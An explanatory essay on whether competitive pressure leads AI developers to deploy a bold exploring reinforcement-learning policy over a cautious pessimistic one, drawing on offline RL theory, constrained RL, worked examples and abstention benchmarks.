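# Whether competition leads developers to deploy a bold exploring AI policy instead of a cautious one

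## The two policies and the argument that competition will undo their separation

In reinforcement learning, AI systems learn by trial and error. Some designs for making it safe train a bold version of a system, which explores and gathers data, and a cautious version, which learns from those data. The developer releases only the cautious version. But the bold version may perform better, which would give a developer with competitors a reason to release it instead. Whether competition would lead developers to do so depends partly on how the technology works and partly on who pays when a bold action goes wrong.

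### Learning by trying uncertain actions

An agent is a program or robot that acts in an environment, meaning its surroundings. After each action, it observes the result and receives a reward, a number that scores how good the result was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase total reward over time. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later. Deployment is the point at which the policy leaves training and is put into use.

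Nobody tells the agent which actions are best, so it has to find out by trying them. If it only repeats what has worked so far, it will miss anything better. Exploration means taking actions with uncertain results to learn what they do.

A delivery robot can cross a warehouse by a corridor or by a shortcut through the loading bay. It has used the corridor 100 times, for an average reward of 5, and the shortcut 4 times, for an average of 6. Four trips are too few for a reliable estimate, so the shortcut's true average reward could be well above or below 6. An optimistic policy values an uncertain action at the top of the range that the data allow, and a pessimistic policy values it at the bottom.

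A simple way to measure the uncertainty is to count how many times the robot has tried each action. If it has tried an action n times, the optimist adds c/√n to the action's average and the pessimist subtracts it, where c is a constant the designer chooses. Suppose both have the same data and c = 4. The optimist values the shortcut at 6 + 2 = 8 and the corridor at 5 + 0.4 = 5.4, so it drives through the loading bay. The pessimist values the shortcut at 6 − 2 = 4 and the corridor at 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, so it stays in the corridor.

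An agent's optimism does no lasting harm in a game that can restart after every loss. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning in effect assumes such a game, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They considered agents guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment that a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent, because it has to keep trying everything, will with probability 1 end up destroyed or incapacitated, provided that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. The theorem concerns an idealised agent with unlimited time, and a real robot need not explore so thoroughly, but the result explains why a designer might want exploration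 to happen outside the real world.

### The split as a recipe

The exploring policy gathers data, and a separate cautious policy learns from it. The developer deploys only the cautious policy to customers.

The recipe begins in a place where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator or a supervised laboratory. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023) formally describe this as two copies of one task that differ only in how much unsafe behaviour they allow. The limits in training are at least as loose as those in deployment, and in a simulator the designer can set them to infinity. In their test task, a wheeled robot has to press a highlighted button, and entering a dangerous area, touching a dangerous object or pressing the wrong button counts toward the limit. They train a single policy and tighten its limits in stages, so their method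 has separate training and deployment settings but only one policy.

*Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses both policies. The explorer starts from existing data and then acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step the algorithm stores the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. The explorer keeps learning as it acts, from the task reward plus a novelty bonus, which in the simplest case has the c/√n form of the warehouse example. When the steps run out, the algorithm trains a second policy from scratch on everything stored. This policy learns from the task reward alone, by a pessimistic method, and is the algorithm's only output. Mark and colleagues aimed to improve task performance rather than safety, but the same method can serve both purposes.

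The second policy is pessimistic because it cannot check its guesses by trying them. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) explain in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a naive learner can grossly overestimate the value of actions that its data barely cover, and will then choose those actions because of the error. One standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, which is the explorer's novelty bonus with the sign reversed and shrinks as the number of recorded tries grows.

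Designs differ in how far apart they keep the two policies. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization*, train several estimators of an action's value. Their exploring policy uses the highest estimate and their cautious policy uses the lowest, but the two are only weakly separated because the algorithm regularly copies the explorer's network weights into the cautious policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address exploration outside a simulator. Their agent explores optimistically and falls back on a conservative policy when necessary.

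Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, apply a similar separation of roles to language models. They train explorers on mathematics problems, with a bonus for correct solutions that are unfamiliar. They discard solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and train a separate student model on the shortest remaining solution to each problem. They then train the student further with a reward for correctness alone. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that the explorer can use methods too aggressive for a model that people will use, because nobody will deploy the explorer. Their student is not pessimistic, so their method separates the two roles without making the deployed model cautious.

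Separating the two policies should allow wide learning without bold behaviour in the world. Suppose the explorer drives through the simulated loading bay until the store holds 400 trips instead of 4, and the average stays at 6. The pessimist's penalty falls from 2 to 0.2, its value for the shortcut rises to 5.8, and the cautious policy now takes the shortcut too. If the bay is dangerous, the explorer has its accidents in the simulator and the average drops. The cautious policy becomes bolder where the data justify it and holds back elsewhere. This assumes that the simulator resembles the warehouse.

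Strong pessimism can in principle offer more than good average performance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent that holds many hypotheses about how the world works. It keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover a fraction β of its total belief, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among them. They prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. The proof requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the general agent requires far too much computation to run. The agent also relies on a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that sometimes acts in its place, to explore for it, because a pessimistic agent explores too little on its own.

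### The argument against its survival

Most writing on whether developers would keep the two policies separate addresses only part of the question. It includes work on pessimistic agents, such as Cohen and Hutter's; discussions of what developers give up to align AI, such as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*; and studies of technology races, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Together, these sources make an argument with four premises.

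1. The explorer, or a less cautious policy trained on the same data, scores better than the cautious policy on what customers measure.
2. The developer gains from the better score, while much of the harm from boldness is rare, comes late or falls on others.
3. Switching is cheap, because the bolder policy already exists or because caution is one adjustable setting.
4. No law, liability, agreement or customer preference outweighs the gain.

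If all four hold, a developer who follows its incentives will abandon the split. It may openly release the explorer, or it may gradually make the released policy less cautious until little caution is left. An outsider would find the gradual change harder to notice, since the company would still have one policy for exploring and another for customers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition can press developers to accept risks they would rather avoid, but that this does not mean competition always reduces safety. Competition alone is therefore not enough to show that developers will deploy the exploring policy, and the argument depends on its other premises.

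The premise about scores concerns the performance gap, which is the explorer's score minus the cautious policy's score on a stated measure. The gap can be negative, because a policy that earns bonuses for novelty may explore when it should be working. The premise therefore also covers a bolder policy trained on the same store with less pessimism. In the warehouse, the cautious policy with c = 4 takes the corridor and averages 5. A policy with c = 2 values the shortcut at 5 and the corridor at 4.8, so it takes the shortcut, and it has averaged 6 on the record so far. The one-point difference per trip is a performance tax, meaning performance given up for safety. Without a tax, there would be no reason to deploy the less safe system, a point made on LessWrong about alignment in general, and the argument would have no basis.

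Developers compete on more than scores. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance from cost and from date, meaning how soon a system is ready. Separating the two policies can be a disadvantage on cost and date too, because the cautious policy needs its own round of training after the explorer has finished, and a developer who deploys the explorer can skip that round.

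The developer's accounts can omit harm. Suppose that on one shortcut trip in a hundred the robot hits a forklift, causing a loss of 500. The shortcut's average is then about 1 instead of 6, and the corridor is a much better route. But there is about a 96% chance that four trial trips will include no collision. The collision is a tail loss, a large loss so rare that ordinary testing seldom reveals it. Even after a collision, the developer's figures may look good if the warehouse or an injured worker bears the loss.

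Premise 4 concerns anything that might make the developer bear the cost of its decision. Liability could charge the 500 to the developer. A law could forbid the release, and an agreement among rivals could remove the fear of losing customers to a bolder product. Customers might also prefer a robot that behaves predictably. Any of these could be strong in one industry and absent in another, so the premise may hold in some industries and not in others.

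### What cheap switching changes

Many safety measures are hard to undo. If a developer filters dangerous material out of a model's training data, it can restore the missing knowledge only by training again, which takes money and time and involves enough people that someone may object. The separation between the two policies is easier to undo. In Mark and colleagues' design, both policies exist when training ends, and the developer chooses between them by choosing which file to release.

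If caution is an adjustable setting, one file can provide both policies. Lowering the parameter β makes Cohen and Hutter's agent bolder. Hong and colleagues train one network to cover every degree of caution. The network takes a number δ between 0 and 1 as an input, and for each action it outputs the largest value that the action's true worth reaches with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the true worth will very probably reach the output value, so a policy that relies on that value is cautious. At δ = 0.9, the output value is optimistic. Hong and colleagues designed the network so that an agent could adjust δ during use based on what it observes, and a developer could also adjust it without retraining. *CFG-Policy* (2026) has a comparable control, a coefficient w that blends a frozen exploration policy with a policy trained on task rewards. At w = 0, the exploration policy acts alone.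 The paper uses this blend to collect data during training, but the same formula would work after release.

A developer that has both policies can also measure how much performance it gives up by deploying the cautious one. With most safety measures, a developer can only estimate how much better the product would have been without them, because nobody has built that version. Here the developer can run both policies on the same test and compare the scores, and so can any manager who asks why the company is deploying the lower-scoring policy.

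Premise 3 does not hold for every design. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) explore with a tree search, a procedure that branches out from promising situations, and then train deployable policies on the best paths it finds. This leaves no bold trained policy, so a developer who wanted one would have to make it. Even where a bolder policy does exist, it may need its own safety tests, and perhaps a regulator's approval, before anyone can sell it. If switching is easy, a developer who has released the bolder policy can also bring back the cautious one soon after an accident. This limits the damage from repeated harms, but not from a single irreversible loss.

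## When the bold policy performs better, and by what measure

The argument against the split starts from a performance gap in favour of the bold policy. To calculate the gap, a developer first has to choose a measure. The usual one in reinforcement learning is expected return, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define for a policy π as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

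Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The performance gap is J(bold) − J(cautious). For the same two policies, the gap can be positive on one measure and negative on another. More data or a change in the conditions of use can also reverse its sign.

Whether the bold policy performs better depends largely on what makes the other one cautious. A policy that is pessimistic about uncertain estimates avoids actions it has little data on, so it gives up less performance as data accumulate. A hard limit on some harm, such as collisions per thousand trips, can rule out an action known to be profitable, and more data will not recover that loss. A policy can also stop to ask a person or decline to act, which takes up people's time or leaves tasks undone. How much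 that matters depends on how the customer weighs an unfinished task against a botched one.

### Pessimism in a choice between two actions

Suppose an agent has tried action A 400 times and action B 16 times. Its margin of uncertainty after n tries is 1/√n, which is the warehouse formula with c = 1.

| Action | Tries | Average reward | Margin | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
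| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The bold policy is optimistic and picks B, while the cautious policy is pessimistic and picks A. Suppose A's true value is 0.70. If B's true value is 0.80, the bold policy does better by 0.10 per decision, and if it is 0.55, the bold policy does worse by 0.15. Both values lie within B's range, so the data do not show which policy performs better. A developer who considered only these two values possible would expect the bold policy to win only if they thought the chance of 0.80 was above 60%.

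More trials of B can close the gap. If B's observed average is 0.80, the bottom of its range passes A's 0.65 after 45 trials, and the cautious policy switches to B. Where pessimism is the only form of caution, a split that works well therefore removes the reason for abandoning it. But getting those trials is difficult. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations and actions that matter, as the main constraint on pessimistic policies that learn from fixed data. Steier advises against deploying such a policy while coverage is poor.

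Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analysed the general problem of picking one action from k using a fixed set of data. Their rule picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√n

A positive α makes the rule optimistic, a negative α makes it pessimistic, and α = 0 makes it ignore uncertainty. They proved that over a wide range of α, positive and negative, the rule's worst-case performance is close to the best any rule can achieve. This kind of worst-case analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer caution.

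The rules perform very differently in particular environments. The pessimistic rule does well if the data thoroughly cover at least one good action. The optimistic rule needs thorough data on all the bad actions, because otherwise it may pick a bad one that nobody has ruled out. In simulations with two actions, Xiao and colleagues found that each rule was better in half the cases. As the number of actions grew, the share of cases in which pessimism did best quickly approached 100%. They chose the well-tested actions in those many-action simulations at random, but a competent explorer would spend most of its trials on promising actions, which should favour the cautious policy further. They also proved that any rule that does well in one environment will do far worse than possible in some other environment.

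The comparison changes again if the released policy keeps learning. If B is worth 0.55, an optimistic policy that learns from use will pick B about 37 more times before the top of B's range drops below A's 0.75, losing about 5.55 in total. If B is worth 0.80, the pessimistic policy loses 0.10 on every decision, because it never tries B and so never learns that B is better. After 56 decisions, its total loss exceeds the optimistic policy's 5.55 and keeps growing.

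In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) proved that optimism has better guarantees over long use, while pessimism has better guarantees over short use if the data cover the actions unevenly. They compared each policy with the best available action and with the policy that collected the data. A company replacing a working system may care more about not doing worse than that system than about finding the best action, and pessimism suits that aim better over short periods.

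Even the meaning of "cautious" depends on the measure. Jiang and Xie point out that a policy guarding against low reward can differ from one guarding against regret, which is the shortfall from the best action. In the two-action example, guarding against low reward still means picking A. But picking A risks a regret of 0.35, if A is worth 0.65 and B is worth 1.00, while picking B risks at most 0.25. A developer worried about missed opportunities could pick B and call it the cautious choice.

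### Limits on cost and the cliff walk

In an example from the Q-learning section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal with a cliff between them. Each step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The bold path, along the cliff's edge, takes 13 steps, and the safest path, along the far side of the grid, takes 17. An agent that never slips therefore scores 4 points higher on the bold path.

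Sutton and Barto's agents do slip, because they explore by moving at random one time in ten. One learning method, Q-learning, learns the path that would be best without random moves, so its agent walks along the edge and occasionally falls. Another, Sarsa, takes the random moves into account and learns the longer path. Sarsa earns more reward during learning, even though Q-learning correctly identifies the shortest path. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up on the edge path.

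The edge path has about ten moves beside the cliff. If a fraction p of those moves slip over the edge, the agent loses about 10 × p × 100 = 1,000p points per walk to falls, ignoring the extra steps after a fall. The safe path is 4 steps longer and loses one point per step, so it does better once p exceeds 0.004, or one move in 250. Sutton and Barto's agents pick among four directions when they move at random, so they slip on about one in 40 moves beside the cliff and should stay well away from it. An agent that slips once in 1,000 moves does better on the edge, where it loses about 14 points per walk instead of 17.

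A policy can also do better in most runs but worse on average. At one slip in 100, about 90% of edge walks finish in 13 steps without a fall, so the edge policy would win most head-to-head comparisons with the safe policy. Yet its average cost is about 23, compared with 17 for the safe policy.

Now suppose the designer adds a hard limit of one fall per 1,000 walks, and the agent slips once in 1,000 moves. The edge path causes about ten falls per 1,000 walks, so the agent may take it on only one walk in ten, even though it earns 3 more per walk than the safe path. The limit therefore lowers the agent's average earnings by 2.7 per walk. The agent already knows the slip rate, so more data would not help.

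Each additional fall the designer permits lets the agent take the edge on another tenth of its walks and adds 0.3 to its reward per walk. Once the limit reaches ten falls, loosening it further gains nothing. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, meaning that each further loosening of the same size gains at most as much as the one before. The proof relies on blending any two policies into a third whose reward and cost lie proportionally between theirs. A developer therefore gains the most from loosening a limit when it is tight, and has less and less reason to continue.

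An operator can already adjust such a limit without retraining. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that takes its remaining cost budget as an input. The method also multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted cost, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions start out equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, setting λ = 2 lowers the second action's probability from 50% to about 12%. The algorithm raises λ after an episode that exceeds the budget and lowers it after one that stays below. This correction reduced average cost in all five test environments and average reward in four. It does not guarantee that the agent stays within the budget, partly because it predicts the cost of only the next step.

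### Declining and asking

Language models provide the clearest figures on declining to answer, because they can respond "I don't know" when unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing. A test that counts only correct answers scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

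OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini, the bolder model, leads by 2 percentage points.

A small penalty for errors reverses the result. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before answering, uses the score

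share correct − k × share wrong

On OpenAI's figures, the bolder model leads by 2 − 49k points under this formula, so its lead disappears once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a correct one. At k = 1, the bolder model scores −51 and the more cautious one −4. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* sets k = 4, which makes answering worthwhile only when a system is at least 80% sure. The two OpenAI models differ in more than caution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caution, but it shows how easily a change of measure can reverse the ranking.

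Customers can already see both kinds of measure. In August 2026, *All evaluations*, a collection of leaderboards from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for accuracy on a knowledge test, at 65%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same test, at 1%. A model can keep that rate low by often declining to answer, so the rate is little evidence of how useful the model is. But a capable model can evidently have a low rate too, since Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, as having the lowest rate, at 4%.

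When a policy asks a person instead of declining, the task still gets done, but it takes some of the person's time. Suppose a correct action earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and asking always leads to the correct action but takes time worth h. A policy that is right with probability p does better to ask whenever h is less than (1 − p)(1 + k). With k = 4, a policy that is right 95% of the time does better to ask if h is below 0.25, and one that is right 99% of the time only if h is below 0.05. The loss from pessimism shrinks as the policy learns more, whereas a fixed rule to ask before every action becomes harder to justify as the policy improves.

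### Which bold policy a developer would sell

A developer who wanted to abandon the split could release the explorer unchanged, release it without its curiosity, or release a less cautious version of the cautious policy. The unchanged explorer is the least attractive of the three.

The raw explorer gives up reward to learn. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, made their agent seek risk early in training, which they describe as trading expected immediate performance for better exploration. A customer who bought such a policy would suffer the poor performance, while much of the benefit would go to later versions. Sentenac and colleagues describe an extreme case. If the data cover every action but one, an optimistic policy used briefly will pick only the untested action, even when several tested ones work well. A surgical robot could not tolerate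 this, but some products could. A system that chooses advertisements, for example, makes a great many low-stakes decisions and can make up for what it loses by experimenting.

Removing the curiosity leaves a policy that acts on its best estimates. In the two-action example, it picks B because 0.75 is more than 0.70. In the cliff example, it is the Q-learning policy without random moves, which reaches the goal in 13 steps. Random moves are trivial to turn off, but if a novelty bonus shaped the explorer's network during training, the developer may have to train it further on the task reward alone. The resulting policy is also prone to overrating actions it has tried only a few times, which is the error that pessimism was meant to correct.

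As in the warehouse, the developer can get much the same behaviour by lowering the caution setting. In the two-action example, the pessimistic policy picks B once c is below 0.25. It then makes the same choice as the explorer without its curiosity, and the developer can still truthfully call it the cautious policy.

### Gradual loosening or an outright swap

The split is therefore more likely to fail through gradual loosening than through an outright swap. A swap is a single decision that somebody has to propose and defend, and the raw explorer is usually a poor product. A caution setting needs regular adjustment for ordinary technical reasons. Cetin and Celiktutan measured the errors that their penalty was supposed to correct, which varied between tasks, stages of training and even repeated runs of the same experiment. They concluded that no fixed penalty could be right throughout. *UNIQ*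 (2026) describes a method that makes the policy more cautious in unfamiliar situations and selects an overall penalty separately for each task. When engineers change such numbers routinely, a change made to beat a rival is hard to distinguish from a technical adjustment.

Developers also have good reasons to build the control. Hong and colleagues report that their agent, which adjusts its own caution during use, outperformed earlier methods in tasks with a fixed set of actions.

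The best test of how a policy's caution is loosened comes from industrial control. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) trained a policy called LION with a setting λ that the user can change after deployment. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the system that produced its data, and at λ = 1 it pursues the highest estimated reward with no penalty for departing from that system. Keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour has much the same effect as pessimism. Swazinna and colleagues advise users to start at 0, raise λ in small steps, and go back as soon as performance drops or the behaviour makes them uncomfortable.

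They evaluated LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. Performance usually rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell. They also worked out where a user would stop on three of the datasets when moving in steps of 0.05:

- With data from a deliberately bad controller that acted at random 40% of the time, the user would go all the way to λ = 1.
- With data from a mediocre controller that never experimented, the user would stop at 0.2.
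- With data from a well-optimised controller that acted at random 60% of the time, the user would stop at 0.35.

These results support the claim that loosening can happen in small, rewarding steps, but not that it continues until little caution remains, since the user stops well short of that in two of the three cases. The user in this test is also a plant operator who bears the consequences of poor control and has no rival.

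Small steps do not work with every design. Swazinna and colleagues also tested MOPO, a method that penalises uncertainty. They trained a separate policy for each size of penalty, then tried the same procedure. Behaviour differed erratically between neighbouring settings. Starting from a penalty of 2.5, the user would have stopped at 2.4 on two datasets and at 2.5 on the third, with worse results than LION's on all three. A developer with separately trained policies may therefore have to choose between the cautious policy and a much bolder one.

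The two-action example has a similar obstacle. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 changes nothing, but the policy abruptly switches to B once c falls below 0.25. A developer who took one small step and saw no gain might give up. A real system makes many decisions with different thresholds, so its average performance should change more smoothly.

A person may not be needed to loosen the setting. In *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) set out to add an autopilot to LION that picks the setting while the system runs.

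Whether a person or an autopilot adjusts the policy, the best setting they find is only the best by the measure they use. On the cliff, with one slip in 100, the average penalty per walk is about 23 for the edge path and 17 for the safe path. If the developer's figures included only a fifth of the penalty for each fall, the edge path's average would appear to be 15, and a developer who carefully loosened the policy for as long as the results improved would end up with one that takes the edge path.

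## Experiments and theorems on what caution costs

The argument's first premise is that the explorer, or a less cautious policy trained on the same data, outperforms the cautious policy. Mark and colleagues tested both versions in simulation. On two locomotion tasks, the explorer did far worse than the cautious policy trained on the explorer's data. On two other tasks, the less cautious policy, trained on the explorer's data without pessimism, learned nothing useful.

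### What curiosity costs the explorer

In Mark and colleagues' algorithm, the explorer earns a novelty bonus while it gathers data, and the cautious policy then learns from those data without the bonus. A robot rarely enters exactly the same situation twice, so counting visits works poorly, and they measured novelty with two neural networks instead. One has fixed random weights and turns each situation into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar situations, and the algorithm adds a multiple of the squared error to the explorer's reward.

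In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and earned nothing for partial progress. There were no earlier data to start from. After a million steps, the robots reached the goal in the following percentages of attempts, with standard errors:

| Robot | Learner without a novelty bonus | Explorer | Retrained cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0 | 18 ± 16 | 48 ± 15 |
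| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 0 | 37 ± 26 | 98 ± 1 |
| Average | 0 | 27.5 | 73 |

The errors are large, and the ant result alone is weak evidence. But in some runs where the explorer never reached the goal when tested, retraining on its data produced a policy that did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the explorer, because a developer who meant to sell it would have tuned it differently. For these tasks, Mark and colleagues increased the weight on the novelty bonus, which helps an explorer gather data but distracts it from the goal. They also sampled rewarded steps for retraining more often than their share of the stored data.

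The exploring policy's main handicap is that it keeps exploring. A policy that maximises task reward plus a bonus is guaranteed to be the best for the task only once the bonus has fallen to zero. A bonus of 1/√n after n visits falls slowly, reaching 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. In a small maze that Mark and colleagues built to illustrate the problem, the goal gave a reward of 1 and the bonus was about 5/√n, so any spot with fewer than 25 visits gave a larger reward than the goal. The best policy for the combined reward did not head for the goal.

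The existing data for this maze showed a long route over a wall. The explorer found a way under the wall but never took it efficiently. The pessimistic policy, which learned from the goal reward alone, combined parts of these wandering trips into the shortest route, which no single trip in the data had followed.

The bonus also did not approach zero on the two larger tasks where Mark and colleagues tracked it. On one, a maze for the four-legged robot, it grew during training.

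Training the cautious policy from scratch could also have caused the improvement, because a network can overfit to the first data it sees. Mark and colleagues tested this by retraining from scratch with the bonus still in place. The resulting policy did much worse than the one trained without the bonus, so the fresh start does not explain the improvement.

A developer could leave out both the curiosity and the pessimism. Mark and colleagues tried this on the four-legged robot's maze and on a task in which a robotic hand moves an object. Both policies failed, although pessimistic training on the same data had succeeded. Their estimates of future reward grew out of control. Pessimism is meant to correct this overrating of untried actions, which spreads because the estimated value of each action depends partly on the estimated value of the next one.

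Other researchers had suggested that ordinary learning would work without pessimism if the explorer covered enough of the environment. Mark and colleagues think their environments were too large for the explorer to do so. In a small enough environment, the bold and cautious policies might both do well, and the developer would then have no reason to choose the bold one.

The experiments did not test a slightly less pessimistic policy, which a developer would be more likely to try. One result favours boldness. In a maze where the existing data left out the area around the goal, an ordinary learner that kept its novelty bonus scored 233, while the split scored 217. The same learner did much worse than the split on the other eight tasks with existing data.

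### How far a pessimistic policy can fall short

A theorem helps explain why the cautious policy can do so well. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a limit on how far a pessimistic policy falls short of the best possible one. Their method takes a task of H steps and works backwards from the last. At step h, it estimates what each action a will earn in each situation s, including the reward from later steps. It then subtracts a margin Γₕ(s, a) large enough to cover the error in the estimate, and the policy takes the action with the highest remaining value. If the margins cover all the errors, which they do with high probability, then

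shortfall ≤ 2 × E*[Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + Γ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H)]

Here E* is the average over the paths the best policy would take. The bound depends only on how much uncertainty the data leave about those paths, so sparse data elsewhere do not weaken it.

The reason is easiest to see in a task with one step. Let m(a) be an action's average reward in the data and v(a) its true value. If the pessimist picks a and the best action is a*, then

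v(a) ≥ m(a) − Γ(a) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ v(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first and last inequalities hold because the margins cover the errors. The middle one holds because the pessimist picks the action whose range has the highest lower bound. The same reasoning for an optimist gives v(a) ≥ v(a*) − 2Γ(a), so the optimist's possible shortfall depends on the margin of the action it picked. Since optimism favours actions with wide margins, the optimist's guarantee is much weaker than the pessimist's.

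Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of an action worth 0.5 and one trial each of 100 actions worth nothing. If rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the luckiest of the 100 will show a reward of about 2.5. A policy that picks the highest average will choose it and lose 0.5 on every decision. A pessimistic policy first subtracts a margin of 3.5/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials of that action. This margin covers all 101 errors about 95% of the time. The lucky action then scores about −1 and the good action about 0.465, so the pessimistic policy picks the good action, and the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.07. Jin and colleagues use a similar example to show how a learner can mistake luck for value, and note that the problem gets worse in tasks with many steps.

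An explorer can make the shortfall small by gathering data along the best path. Jin and colleagues studied a class of environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They proved that if a steady share of the data covers the best path, the bound on the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve it. The bound also grows with the square of the task length, H, so a task twice as long needs about 16 times as many runs for the same guarantee.

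The theorem applies to any method of collecting data, including one that changes as the explorer learns. The explorer does not know in advance which path is best, so it has to cover many. Steier describes exploration that begins before anyone has specified a reward and gathers enough data to support whatever goal comes later. In an environment with a finite number of situations, S, this increases the amount of data required by a factor of S.

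Jin and colleagues also proved that, in their linear setting, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than their pessimistic one from the same data. A bolder policy may still do better in a particular environment. Xiao and colleagues showed that, when choosing a single action, optimistic rules can match pessimistic ones in the worst case. Jin and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a pessimistic method can give up very little performance, but not that bolder methods always give up more.

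### When the world keeps presenting new situations

The guarantee weakens when the best policy visits situations that the data do not cover. Steier measures this with the ratio of how often the target policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100, and the amount of data required rises accordingly. If the data never include the situation, the ratio is infinite, and no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

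Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and step 51 always presents something new. The policy can collect a reward of up to 50 from that step on, so the margin there may be as large as 50. Twice that margin is 100, the maximum reward for the whole task, so the theorem guarantees nothing. More runs do not help if step 51 presents something different and new in each one.

According to Cohen and Hutter, an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. If the environment also changes over time, an action that was safe in a given state last year may no longer be safe. Learning systems can partly overcome this by generalising. In Jin and colleagues' linear setting, a new situation counts as covered if its features resemble those in the data. A delivery robot that has driven around many boxes does not need to have seen a particular one before,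 but it may have no useful experience of a flooded floor.

A simulator can present rare situations on purpose, but only those its designers can model. Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the same environment the policy will face, which a simulator only approximates. Jiang and Xie point out that medicine, education and recommendation systems are especially hard to simulate, where patients, students and users are part of the environment. In these fields, the explorer would have to experiment on real people, which the split was meant to avoid.

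### Two recent experiments with limits on harm

Mark and colleagues measured only task performance. Two papers from 2026 also measured whether the policies kept within limits on harm.

Wendl and colleagues let a bold policy learn in the real environment, with a cautious policy ready to take over. Their algorithm, SOOPER, limits the harm allowed in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far, the harm it predicts if the agent takes the bold policy's action and then follows the cautious policy, and a penalty for uncertainty in that prediction. The bold policy acts if the total is below the limit, and otherwise the cautious policy acts. For example, if the limit is 10, the harm so far is 4 and the predicted harm is 3, the bold policy may act with a penalty of 2, which makes the total 9, but not with a penalty of 4, which makes it 11.

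The algorithm learns a model of the environment from its data and trains the bold policy in that model. Each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the bold policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. So the bold policy learns to avoid triggering a takeover when it can safely earn more by itself.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm keeps expected harm within the budget in every episode, and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a cautious policy that is safe from the start, an environment that changes smoothly, and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. The budget limits total expected harm, so the proof does not guarantee that the agent will avoid any particular disastrous state, a problem Wendl and colleagues leave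 for future work.

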